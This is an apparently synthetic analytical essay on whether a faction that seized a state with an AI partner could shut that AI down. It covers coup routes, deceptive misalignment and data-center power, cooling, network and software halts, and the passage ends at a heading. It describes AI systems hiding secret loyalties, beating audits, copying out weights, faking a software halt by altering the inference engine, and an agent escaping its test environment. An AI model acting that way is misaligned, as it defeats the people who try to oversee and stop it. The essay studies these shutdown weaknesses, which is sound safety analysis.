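# Physical Control of Compute as a Check on an AI Partner After a Seizure of Power

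## A human faction, its AI partner and the machines the AI runs on

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power in which AI systems do much of the work that soldiers, officials and other supporters did in earlier coups. Nobody has carried one out. Such a coup would let a very small group, perhaps a single person, take and keep a country with few other people in a position to object. It is unclear who would be in charge afterwards, because the human faction that took power would depend on an AI partner that might have aims of its own. This partner would be a set of AI systems, usually many copies of one or a few models. The faction's obvious safeguard is that it holds the buildings that house the AI's machines and can cut the power. How well this safeguard works depends on what the AI does for the regime and on what the AI physically is.

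### How a handful of people could take a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, begins with the point that every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed other people. Armies need soldiers, ministries need civil servants and the economy needs workers, and any of these people can leak information, strike or refuse to cooperate. In an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where the military took power but handed the country back to a more democratic regime after discontent spread through so many parts of society that ruling became unworkable.

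A plotter doesn't need everybody, though. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers don't want to shoot one another, so most try to work out who is winning and join that side. A general who captures the radio station, announces victory and meets no visible resistance is most of the way to taking power. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest can't tell what their colleagues think. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect the same of each other.

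Advanced AI could do the work of people who might refuse to help seize power. Davidson and his co-authors describe systems that beat top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they wrote that this was far beyond existing AI. A head of state could have the whole AI workforce built to obey him alone, which they call singular loyalty. An executive at an AI company could train systems that pass every test but secretly serve him, and could order each generation to build the same loyalty into the next. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves, giving them superhuman hackers and strategists that their opponents lack.

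The report then describes several routes to power. Military robots might follow one person's orders by design, or because of a hidden loyalty that nobody detected. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else might break into the state's robots, which would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software. A company with its own factories might build a drone army before anyone noticed. None of these routes requires a fully automated military. Davidson tells Filan that 10% of the machines would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, which extends Singh's argument about bystanders to robots.

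The bigger change comes after the coup. A general strike loses its force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and the faction can replace even its own supporters once they become inconvenient. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contains much the same analysis. Anthropic wants Claude to count itself among the "many hands" that a power grab has always needed, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic itself asks. If Claude's training achieves this, a faction can't use the normal model. It would need a version that never refuses, or one trained for loyalty from the start. Either way, its partner would lack one of the usual safeguards.

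Militaries have their own reasons to automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 position paper, predicts that commanders will come to see faster and perhaps cheaper AI as the responsible choice, and asks whether such systems could still let a human disobey. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

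Estimates of how likely this is are mostly guesswork, as the forecasters admit. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Most of that involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader total about 8%, since a government can usually see a company growing too powerful and stop it. Guesses from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, range from 2% to 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing hard power is much harder than AI safety researchers tend to suppose, though he is mainly addressing scenarios in which a rogue AI overthrows governments by itself.

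The 23% estimate is conditional on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend, and the 2% to 20% range is conditional on AI not taking over. Neither therefore covers the case where an off-switch matters most, when a faction wrongly believes its AI will stay obedient.

### Why the AI might have aims of its own

An AI system is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended, and misaligned if it has different ones. A deceptively misaligned system acts as if it has the intended goals for as long as doing so serves its actual ones.

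A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it keeps steering towards some outcome as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. An AI's goals can be misaligned because developers don't write them into the system line by line. They train the system until it behaves well on the tests they have thought to set, and one that is loyal to the faction could score the same as one that only acts loyal while the faction is useful. The AI Futures Project scenario, in which a chief executive secretly makes his company's AI loyal to himself, ends with this problem. From the outside, the story looks basically the same as one in which the AI exploits the executive and later turns on him. Because he can't inspect the AI's goals, he would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead with the plan.

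Plotting a coup makes an AI harder to control. In an online discussion of the Forethought report, its co-author Lukas Finnveden points out that a coup leader has to trust the AI in order to seize power and can't easily use people to keep it in check, because most people oppose the plan. A reply to *AI-enabled coups*, the report's summary on the forum LessWrong, says a plotter would probably also teach the AI to hide its loyalties and beat audits, deploy it widely without proper safeguards, and carry out plans from an AI adviser that nobody in the group fully understands. To work against the plotter, a misaligned AI would need the same ability to hide its loyalties from auditors. The reply adds that such an AI might seek out a faction itself, offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence with each deal. The commenter compares this "divide and rule" strategy with the methods of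 the conquistadors.

An AI's obedience in the first months after a coup is weaker evidence of loyalty than the faction would like, because a misaligned AI that still needs the faction's cover gives up very little by handing over power. The faction can argue that an AI appears loyal if it was capable of taking a country, took it, and then gave it to the person who had asked. In the *AI-enabled coups* thread, Finnveden at first treats this as substantial evidence that alignment is working. Another participant asks why a misaligned AI that found people useful for taking the United States would stop finding them useful the next day. Finnveden largely concedes, and describes a leader who believes he is in charge while the AIs keep him on because a human figurehead is convenient in international politics. The Forethought report also allows that a coup with deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed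 for a time, until the AI seizes power for itself.

### Weights, chips and data centers

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, hold what it has learned. They are stored as a file, which for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with access to the file can copy it, including to places the faction doesn't own.

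The file does nothing until chips run it. AI developers use specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out many calculations at once. Technicians mount several chips in each server and stack the servers in racks, which are cabinets with power and network connections. A data center is a building that holds halls of these racks, along with the electrical supply, cooling and networks that keep them running. The term "compute" covers all of this, from the chips to the building.

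Developers train a model by feeding examples to a network, whose weights an algorithm adjusts when the output is wrong. The first and heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a model, or inference, means loading the finished weights onto chips and giving the model a task. One running copy needs far fewer chips than training did, although newer models that reason through many steps before answering use more compute for inference than earlier models. If a faction stops training, it loses the next AI, but the current one can still run. To shut that one down, the faction must stop every set of chips running its weights.

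Figures in the Forethought paper can be used to estimate how many chips one AI worker needs. The paper credits an Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, with 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumes that it achieves 40% of that in practice, or 8 × 10¹⁴. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If an AI worker needed as many operations as a brain, one chip could run 80 workers on the lowest estimate, while one worker would need 125 chips on the highest. The paper considers the low end more plausible.

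That spread affects which parts of a regime could run outside the data center. No automated regime exists, so any division of labor is an inference from what each job needs. Planning, weapons design, hacking, propaganda, ministry paperwork and analyzing surveillance of a whole population all need large models, many copies and pooled data. These jobs would run at large sites, as would training the AI's successors. A drone or a police robot has a battery and a much weaker chip, and it can't wait for a signal from a distant data center to avoid hitting a wall. It would steer, balance and recognize what is in front of it using its own chip, and make enough decisions on board to keep working when the radio link drops.

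More of the AI's work will probably move from data centers to the machines it controls. Developers can already train a small model on a large model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and keep much of the large model's ability. A police robot in such a regime might receive its assignments from a data center but run its reflexes on its own chip. If the data center shut down, the robot would get no new assignments, but it would still have its reflexes and any standing orders it carried.

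### An invented case

Suppose twelve people have seized a mid-sized country with the help of an AI partner. They hold three large data centers, each with 100,000 chips roughly as powerful as an H100, and the same AI runs at all three. It plans for the faction, does most of the government's office work and directs an automated police force of drones and ground robots, which have their own chips for movement and recognition. At the data centers, the AI operates the doors, cameras and power equipment and schedules the machines that do most of the repairs. About sixty human staff remain there. The faction chose them for their loyalty and trusts them as much as it trusts anyone.

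By Forethought's figures, those 300,000 chips could run between 2,400 and 24 million AI workers. With only 2,400, the faction would struggle to staff one ministry, even if they worked around the clock. Twenty-four million is more than the workforce of most countries, and a faction with that many workers would have little need for its citizens' cooperation.

The faction's twelve members don't spend much time on whether their AI partner is aligned. They own the sites and hold the keys to the gates, and no one in the country disputes their right to order a shutdown. Even so, it is unclear whether they could turn the AI off.

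## What it takes to be able to switch off an AI partner

"Turning the AI off" could mean several different acts, and a faction might be able to do only some of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an off-switch as a mechanism for the effective shutdown of a system. To apply that description to the twelve people and their three data centers, we have to know what the system consists of and what would make a shutdown effective.

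### Jobs, sites, models and all AI compute

The smallest thing that can be stopped is a single job. The software firm MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. It blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs, but the model behind the agent keeps running for everyone else.

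*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to stop a site: cutting off both the main and backup power to the data center, or unplugging particular chips and leaving the rest of the building on. Cutting power to the whole building also shuts down any other important computing inside. If one of the faction's three sites were shut down, the AI would keep running at the other two with a third fewer chips.

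In June 2026 Anthropic came close to stopping one model everywhere. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the U.S. Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. But the order restricted who could use the models, not whether they ran, and Anthropic finished restoring access on July 1.

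The faction needs to stop its partner everywhere. If it can't tell which chips are running the partner, it has to stop all AI compute. This is the broadest shutdown possible, and it also takes away any other AI the faction might have used as a replacement.

Shutdown also differs from milder and harsher measures. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, lists throttling separately from shutting down. Throttling could mean slower inference, fewer users or less compute. A throttled AI does less work, but it can still plan and give orders. Retraining changes the weights in the hope of changing the AI's goals, and it needs running chips. Destruction means deleting every copy of the weights, which the bill would forbid after an emergency order by requiring the company to preserve them. A shutdown is therefore closer to a pause, since anyone who still has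 the weights and enough chips can restart the AI.

### Having the right and having the ability

The faction has nominal control if everyone recognizes its right to order a shutdown, and effective control if it can carry out the shutdown without the AI partner's cooperation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Nominal control includes only the ability to set the goal.

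Chin and colleagues add that control comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and at what level. The faction might have effective control of a single rack but not of the AI as a whole. A guard who can reach the main breaker might have more effective control of a site than the head of state.

In ordinary cases too, people with the authority to stop an AI system often lack the means to do it themselves. In the June episode, the government gave the order, but only Anthropic's compliance made it work, because Anthropic had the means to carry it out. Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element in cases of physical harm and cases involving agents was usually technical capacity. None of these incidents involved an AI partner running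 a state, so they are weak evidence of how often a faction's order would fail.

### The argument for physical control

The faction's confidence rests on an argument that looks very solid:

1. The AI partner can't act without compute.
2. Compute can't run without power, cooling and upkeep.
3. The faction controls the power, cooling and upkeep.
4. So the faction can stop the AI partner.
5. So the AI partner has to take the faction's wishes into account.

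The first two premises are close to plain facts about machines, although a loss of power matters within seconds or minutes and a loss of upkeep only over months. In the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers a version of the argument as it applies to AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He grants that humans could unplug the servers and that this would hinder the AIs, but he takes little comfort from it because he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown. As speculative examples, he suggests that they might recruit people to rent servers for them, or fake normal operation so that a company's own machines became their base. After a coup, though, the AI partner would start with much of what Karnofsky's AIs have to acquire, including powerful human allies and a role in running the buildings that house the servers.

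The move from 4 to 5 also needs support. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a bargaining model in which people have two sources of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them. The first is the AI's dependence on what they supply, which is 1 − θ if it could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them. The second is the damage they could do if bargaining failed, γ, also measured as a fraction of full output. The AI will agree to leave people a share of resources only if that share is smaller than 1 − θ + γ.

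Suppose the AI could produce 90% of its output without the faction, and the faction could destroy another 5% in a fight. The faction's leverage is then 0.10 + 0.05, so the AI would leave it less than 15% of the resources. A switch that stopped everything would put the whole 90% at risk, raising γ to 0.90 and the faction's leverage to 100%. The faction could demand at most that share, and what it got would depend on how well it bargained. The model therefore supports step 5 only in proportion to how much of the AI the faction can actually stop.

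Mohseni also finds that whoever controls a chokepoint has leverage. If the AI can get the same input from any of several groups, each has little to bargain with. If each of the three data centers has its own commander and the AI needs only one center, it could play the commanders off against each other. The phrase "the faction controls" in premise 3 hides this possibility and several others.

### Five conditions inside the third premise

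Premise 3 is true in the nominal sense from the day of the coup. But the argument works only if the premise is also true in the effective sense and the faction would still be in power after the shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the "just switch it off" argument assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. For a faction, these assumptions become conditions of speed, reach and survivability. If the AI partner helps run the data centers, there are two more conditions, independence and obedience.

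Reach means the shutdown covers every place the AI runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centers, and much harder if it has spread across personal computers. The twelve people would need to know that no copy is running outside their three sites, and that the smaller models in the police robots can't continue the partner's plans.

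Independence means that no step of the shutdown passes through systems the AI operates. Perez notes that a language model only produces output, and a separate program turns it into action. Ordinary measures such as revoking a credential or cutting a connection can stop that program, whatever the model produces. This helps the faction only if someone other than the AI controls the credentials and connections. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the AI can't alter, disable or get around.

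Obedience means that everyone needed for the shutdown will do their part. That includes the person at the breaker, whoever passes on the order, the guard who opens the gate, and the operator who would otherwise start the backup generators.

The shutdown must be fast enough to take effect before the AI can respond. Axios reports that OpenAI now has its responders pause a suspicious agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A one-terabyte file of weights can cross a ten-gigabit-per-second network link in about 13 minutes, less than half that time. An AI that hides its intentions could also prepare weeks before anyone in the faction becomes suspicious, let alone orders a shutdown.

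Survivability means that the faction's members stay alive and keep governing after the shutdown. Perez imagines an AI that diverts power from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Even after the AI is switched off, the plants need days to recover. A faction whose AI also runs its police would have to get through those days without police.

Reach, independence, obedience and speed together amount to effective control. Effective control can work as a check if it is also survivable, because a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would destroy the person making it.

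### Three hard cases

Suppose the leader has a shutdown button wired through building software that the AI runs. The leader presses it once a month as a drill, and the servers go down every time. The button still fails the independence condition, because each drill shows only that the AI lets it work when the AI has no reason to interfere. Software in the shutdown path is a known weakness even without an AI. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A breaker that a person opens by hand would avoid this problem, provided the AI doesn't also run the backup power supply.

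A technician may still be willing to cut the power on the leader's order even though the faction abolished his post last year, when robots took over his work. But he no longer has a pass, and the wiring may be different from what he remembers. The obedience condition requires that the necessary acts will happen, so it fails unless someone else can do his part. The faction could rehire him, but the shutdown would be delayed while he relearned the site. A faction might well abolish such posts on purpose, as part of the move to loyal AI that Davidson and colleagues describe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a general pattern in which an organization can keep its legal authority and physical access while intervention gets harder, because it no longer has a workable alternative to the system.

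The last case is a leader who has a working button but is afraid to press it because he thinks the regime would collapse. If he is right, he has effective control but fails on survivability, and the button gives him little power over the AI. If he is wrong, all five conditions might hold and only his fear stops him. People often fail to use a stop even when using it would do them little harm. Perez cites a finding that only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. He also describes a man who was trapped at the foot of a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

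The five conditions are necessary for a check but not quite sufficient, since the AI must also believe that someone would use the switch. If it correctly predicts that the leader would hesitate, it has no reason to give way to him, though it would have one if it wrongly expected him to use the switch.

### Why the odds fall so quickly

All five conditions have to hold at the same time, so a faction can be fairly confident about each one and still have poor odds overall. Suppose each has a 90% chance of holding on the day the faction needs it, and the conditions are statistically independent, so the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 70% each, it is 17%. To reach 90% overall, the faction would need about 98% on every condition. These inputs are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real site.

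The conditions wouldn't be statistically independent. If each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold could be as low as 50%, if no two ever failed on the same day, or as high as 90%, if they always failed together. When the individual chances stay fixed, clustered failures raise the overall chance, but automation lowers the individual chances.

Replacing the faction's sixty data center staff with robots that the AI directs would weaken every condition. Obedience would weaken because nobody on site could pull a breaker, and independence would weaken because orders to the robots would go through the AI. A shutdown would take longer because someone would have to drive out from the capital. The faction would also have more to fear from a shutdown, since restarting the site by hand would be harder. Reach would weaken because nobody would be walking the halls, where they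 might notice an extra rack. If the decision lowered every condition from 90% to 70%, the overall chance would drop from 59% to 17% by the earlier multiplication.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. An automatic cutoff acts faster than any guard, but it adds software that the AI might be able to alter. A manual breaker keeps the AI's software out of the shutoff step, but it makes the faction rely on whoever is stationed at the breaker.

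A backup switch would help if it failed for different reasons from the main one. If two switches each work 59% of the time and fail independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one works. If both run through the same AI-operated network and fail together, the chance stays at 59%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that the number of safeguards is less informative than what they all depend on.

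Even these figures are too favorable to the faction, because they apply to a test on a random day, and a misaligned AI could choose the day. It needs only one of the five conditions to fail, and if it schedules the repairs and the guards' shifts, it may know about the failure before the faction does.

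## Cutting power, cooling and network connections at the data center

The most direct way for the twelve people to stop their AI partner at one of their sites is to cut its electricity. A server stores almost no energy and shuts down within a few hundredths of a second of losing power. Stopping the supply is hard because engineers usually build data centers to keep the chips running through a power failure, and the backup equipment responds to a deliberate cut as it would to an outage caused by a storm.

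An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts (MW). The rest of the server hardware, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so each of the faction's sites uses about 140 MW, the average use of more than 100,000 American homes.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a site of this size over a high-voltage line that ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. It then passes through switchgear, a row of cabinets whose large breakers divide the supply among the halls and select either the grid or the site's own generators. Batteries between the switchgear and the racks, known as an uninterruptible power supply, provide power until the generators start if the grid fails. Smaller panels then distribute the current to each rack.

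Any breaker on this route opens in a fraction of a second, but only those downstream of the batteries stop the chips straight away.

| Point in the chain | Who can interrupt it, and how | Effect on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | The utility's control room by software command, or a worker at the breaker by hand | None at first, because batteries and then generators take over |
| Main switchgear | The site's operators, by software or by hand | Usually the same as at the substation |
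| Generators | The site's operators, by software or at each machine's control panel | None while the grid is on; after a grid cut, the chips stop when the batteries run down, usually within minutes |
| Battery output | A technician at the cabinet, or an emergency power-off button | The racks on that circuit stop at once, unless they have a second supply |
| Rack | A technician at the breaker, or a software command if the power strip accepts one | One rack stops at once |

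A signal from the control room can trip most large breakers, and so can a person pushing a mechanical button on the front. The button works whatever the software is doing, but software may be able to close a motor-driven breaker again a moment later. Electricians working on a circuit prevent this by putting their own padlock on the open breaker. A padlock costs little and would give the faction some independence from its AI partner.

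Disconnecting racks one at a time would be far too slow. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, 100,000 chips fill 3,125 racks, and one person spending 30 seconds on each rack would need 26 hours. Many data centers also supply power to every server through two separate paths, so the servers may keep running after a single breaker is opened.

Data centers switch to backup power automatically. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip several times, and about 60 data centers drawing 1,500 MW switched to backup supplies without a request from the grid operator. Staff had to reconnect them to the grid by hand.

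But some AI sites lack this protection. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a new site in Atlanta would run its GPUs without on-site generators or battery backup, because the local grid was reliable enough that they weren't worth the cost. If the faction had captured buildings of that design, opening the substation breakers would stop the AI at once. The faction would therefore need to know whether its data center has backup power to predict whether a grid cut would stop the AI immediately or only give warning.

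### The emergency power-off button

Many server rooms have an emergency power-off that the faction could use. This control, often a covered red button near the door, trips the breakers that feed the equipment and disconnects the batteries. It exists mainly to protect firefighters, who might otherwise spray water on live equipment. Its wiring is usually separate from the building's software, so it comes close to meeting the independence condition for the room it serves.

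US electrical rules don't require every data center to have an emergency power-off button. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states adopt in some form, allows looser wiring rules for computer rooms if the designer provides a way to disconnect the electronic equipment and the room's dedicated cooling. The controls must be grouped, labeled and within reach of authorized staff and emergency crews. A designer who follows the code's ordinary wiring rules can leave these controls out.

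There is also an exception for systems that must run continuously for reasons such as public safety, national security or business continuity. These systems can omit the remote controls if they meet several conditions, including an approved procedure for cutting the power and qualified staff who are always available to advise emergency crews.

Operators have good reason to use these exemptions, because one mistaken press can shut down a whole hall, and a regime that depended on its data centers would have even more reason. Once robots replaced the sixty staff, nobody would be left to meet the condition about qualified people, but a government that writes its own building code could drop it.

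Cutting power to a data center can take hours if the building has no central cut-off. In March 2021, a fire destroyed a data center in Strasbourg belonging to the French company OVHcloud. The local fire service reported that the building had no central cut-off, and crews needed about three hours to turn off the power, even though they had the legal right to do so and nobody was resisting them.

The faction could install its own buttons, one for each hall, with wiring that bypasses the building software. This would cost almost nothing compared with 100,000 chips. The faction would have to accept more accidental outages, and it would want people it trusted to run the cables, since the AI directs most of the repair machines. It would also have to test the buttons now and then. Unlike a drill through AI-run software, a successful test would be real evidence that the buttons work, at least until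 someone or something next worked on the wiring.

### Cooling and network links

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. If the cooling pumps or fans stop, the chips heat up, slow down and then switch off at a temperature limit built into the hardware. This takes minutes, or less in densely packed racks cooled by liquid. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago halted trading for about ten hours at CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets.

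Cooling is still a poor off-switch. Technicians can stop pumps and close valves by hand, but software called a building management system normally makes most of the changes, using readings from the site's sensors. In 2018, Google let an AI system run the cooling at some of its data centers. Every five minutes, the AI chose new settings based on thousands of sensor readings, and a separate control system checked them against safety limits. Operators could end the AI's control at any time, and conventional automatic rules then took over. This override was useful because Google had kept the older system working. If a faction let its AI partner replace every other controller, no other system could take over the cooling when the faction ended the AI's control.

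Cutting the network takes effect immediately. An engineer can send a command to the routers, or someone can unplug the fiber where it enters the building. Large sites usually have at least two separate routes in, and any wireless link would have to be cut separately. Even a complete cut leaves the AI running inside the building, so it is an extreme form of throttling. The AI could no longer send assignments to police robots or work with its copies at the other two sites, but it would still run the doors and cameras at its own site.

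The twelve people in the faction would also have to send any remote shutdown command before cutting a site's network, or the command might not reach the site. In October 2021 a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. It also disabled the remote tools that engineers would normally have used to fix the problem, so they had to go to the sites, where security measures slowed them down. Facebook's services were down for about six hours.

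### Disconnection by the grid operator

The faction could also have the power company disconnect the site, which wouldn't require cooperation from anyone inside the data center. Grid operators already plan for such cuts. When demand is about to exceed supply, they order firm load shed, which means blackouts that customers can't refuse. In February 2021 ERCOT, the operator of the grid that serves most of Texas, ordered cuts that reached 20,000 MW.

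Texas has since added data centers to its plans. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* took effect when the governor signed it on June 20, 2025, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025). Its connection standards apply to new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 MW, unless the state's Public Utility Commission sets a lower threshold. The faction's 140 MW sites would exceed that threshold.

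Some of these large sites have backup generators that can carry at least half of their demand. In an energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves available through the market, it can have the utility order these sites to start their generators or reduce their load. The utility must also have a procedure, and any equipment it needs, for curtailing customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, during firm load shed. This requirement covers customers of any size, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Utility Dive reported at the signing that the law pairs this mandatory curtailment with a voluntary program. ERCOT pays participating sites of 75 MW or more to cut demand and must give them at least 24 hours' notice.

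These measures are meant to take load off the grid, not to stop computers. A site that starts its generators complies fully with the backup provision, even though its chips keep running.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205* covers large customers that set up beside existing power plants. In July 2026 the commission let a data center connect next to a wind farm on condition that it cut its load rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). That month it also adopted standards to prevent cascading outages (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Events like the one in Virginia help explain why regulators would want data centers to stay connected through a disturbance as well as disconnect on command.

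The Texas Public Utility Commission adopted its wider connection standards on September 18, after dropping a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) also reports that in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audits a queue of 474,000 MW. A faction could use such a pause to limit how much compute its AI partner gets next year, but the pause would not affect chips that are already running.

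Data centers have also cut their power use on request. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait. Google has agreed with several US utilities to cut up to 1,000 MW at critical times. In Québec, a tariff for cryptocurrency miners lets the utility order them to cut their power use to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. These arrangements are good evidence that large computing sites can reduce their power use quickly without harm. But in Phoenix the site's own software made the cuts, and if an AI partner ran that software, the faction would have to rely on the AI to limit its own power.

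A breaker at the substation avoids that problem only if someone other than the AI controls the grid. A regime that trusted the AI with most of its office work might well let it dispatch electricity too. The faction would then need a line worker who could open the breaker by hand.

### What happens after a grid cut

Suppose one of the faction's sites has backup batteries that last five minutes at full load and enough diesel for 48 hours. Both figures are within the normal range. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site for its ratings, and many operators keep more.

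At noon on Monday the utility opens the breaker. The batteries take the load without interruption, and within about ten to fifteen seconds the generators start and begin to take over. By one minute past noon the site is running steadily again. The AI partner has lost no computing capacity, and its own instruments show that someone has cut the grid power. The chips stop at noon on Wednesday, when the 48 hours of fuel run out. With the minimum of 12 hours' fuel, they would stop at midnight on Monday.

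If people at the site had also kept the generators from starting, the chips would have stopped after five minutes, at five past twelve, instead of after two days.

The fuel may last longer than two days, because the AI can use less power. If it shut down 90% of its chips, and cooling and other loads fell in proportion, the fuel would last 20 days and the batteries alone would last 50 minutes. Using the figures from the hypothetical case, the remaining 10,000 chips could still run between 80 and 800,000 AI workers. At the upper end, the AI would lose very little that mattered to its position in the first weeks.

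Diesel's bulk helps the faction because the site would need at least one delivery an hour at full load, and the faction could block the road. Generating 140 MW takes roughly 36,000 liters an hour, more than an ordinary road tanker carries, and a 48-hour supply is about 1.7 million liters. But at a tenth of the load, two or three tankers a day would be enough.

An on-site gas plant removes even the 48-hour limit. Developers have turned to gas partly because they can't get grid connections fast enough. The AI company xAI, for example, brought in dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis. Such a plant can draw fuel for as long as the pipeline has pressure, so cutting the grid connection may not affect the site at all. The faction would also have to stop the gas, so its ability to shut down the site would depend on whoever runs the pipeline. Solar panels with large batteries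 would be even harder to cut off from outside, although supplying 140 MW around the clock that way takes a great deal of land.

Cutting grid power alone is therefore a poor threat against a well-supplied site, because it takes effect late and reveals the faction's intentions to the AI. To stop the chips within minutes, the faction needs people who can get to the generators and batteries, so control again depends on who is on site and whose orders they follow.

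### Stopping the model with software

Software can stop a model without cutting the power. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model jobs on the company's research machines and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the system as one of several layers of defense, along with isolated test environments and monitoring.

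The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how the halt works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds something dangerous, it can raise an alert, or it can itself pause the job by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission system, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

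Control Room also fails safe, which is the most useful idea in its design for the faction. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engine rejects every request that depends on it until service returns. An AI that disabled Control Room would therefore shut itself down, whereas cutting the wire to an ordinary shutdown button would stop the button from working.

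The 35 seconds start when the order is given, though, and the time before the order can be much longer. On September 20, 2026, before the company announced Control Room, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and onto the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If a 35-second halt had immediately followed the acknowledgment, the episode would have lasted about 16 minutes.

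Whether halting the AI in 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the AI has prepared. At ten gigabits per second, it could send out less than 5% of its weights in that time. At 400 gigabits per second, which a large data center's outside links can exceed, it could send all of them in 20 seconds. A limit on outgoing traffic, set in equipment that the AI can't change, would help the faction more than halting the AI a few seconds sooner.

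OpenAI's system also depends on the inference engine to carry out the check. That is a reasonable arrangement while people the company trusts control the engine's code and the models are confined to their jobs. In the faction's data centers, the AI partner might well maintain the engine as part of its ordinary work. It could then leave Control Room untouched and alter the engine so that it no longer asked for permission. The faction's screen would show every job as stopped. Safe failure gives no protection against this, because from Control Room's side nothing would have failed. (A permission check inside the chip itself would be harder to alter.)

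The faction could check for such a deception by reading an electricity meter on the site's incoming line, with none of the AI's software in between. Idle chips use far less power than busy ones, so a real halt should make the site's demand fall steeply within moments. This test would expose a halt that was entirely fake, but it might miss a few thousand chips still working in a building where 100,000 had been running.

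A software halt is very useful against an AI unless the AI controls the software, in which case it is of very little use. The faction might still try it first, because it is fast and easily reversed, and have people standing at the power-off buttons in case the metered power draw didn't fall. If those people were not already in place, a failed halt would only warn the AI.

### What damage has done to real data centers

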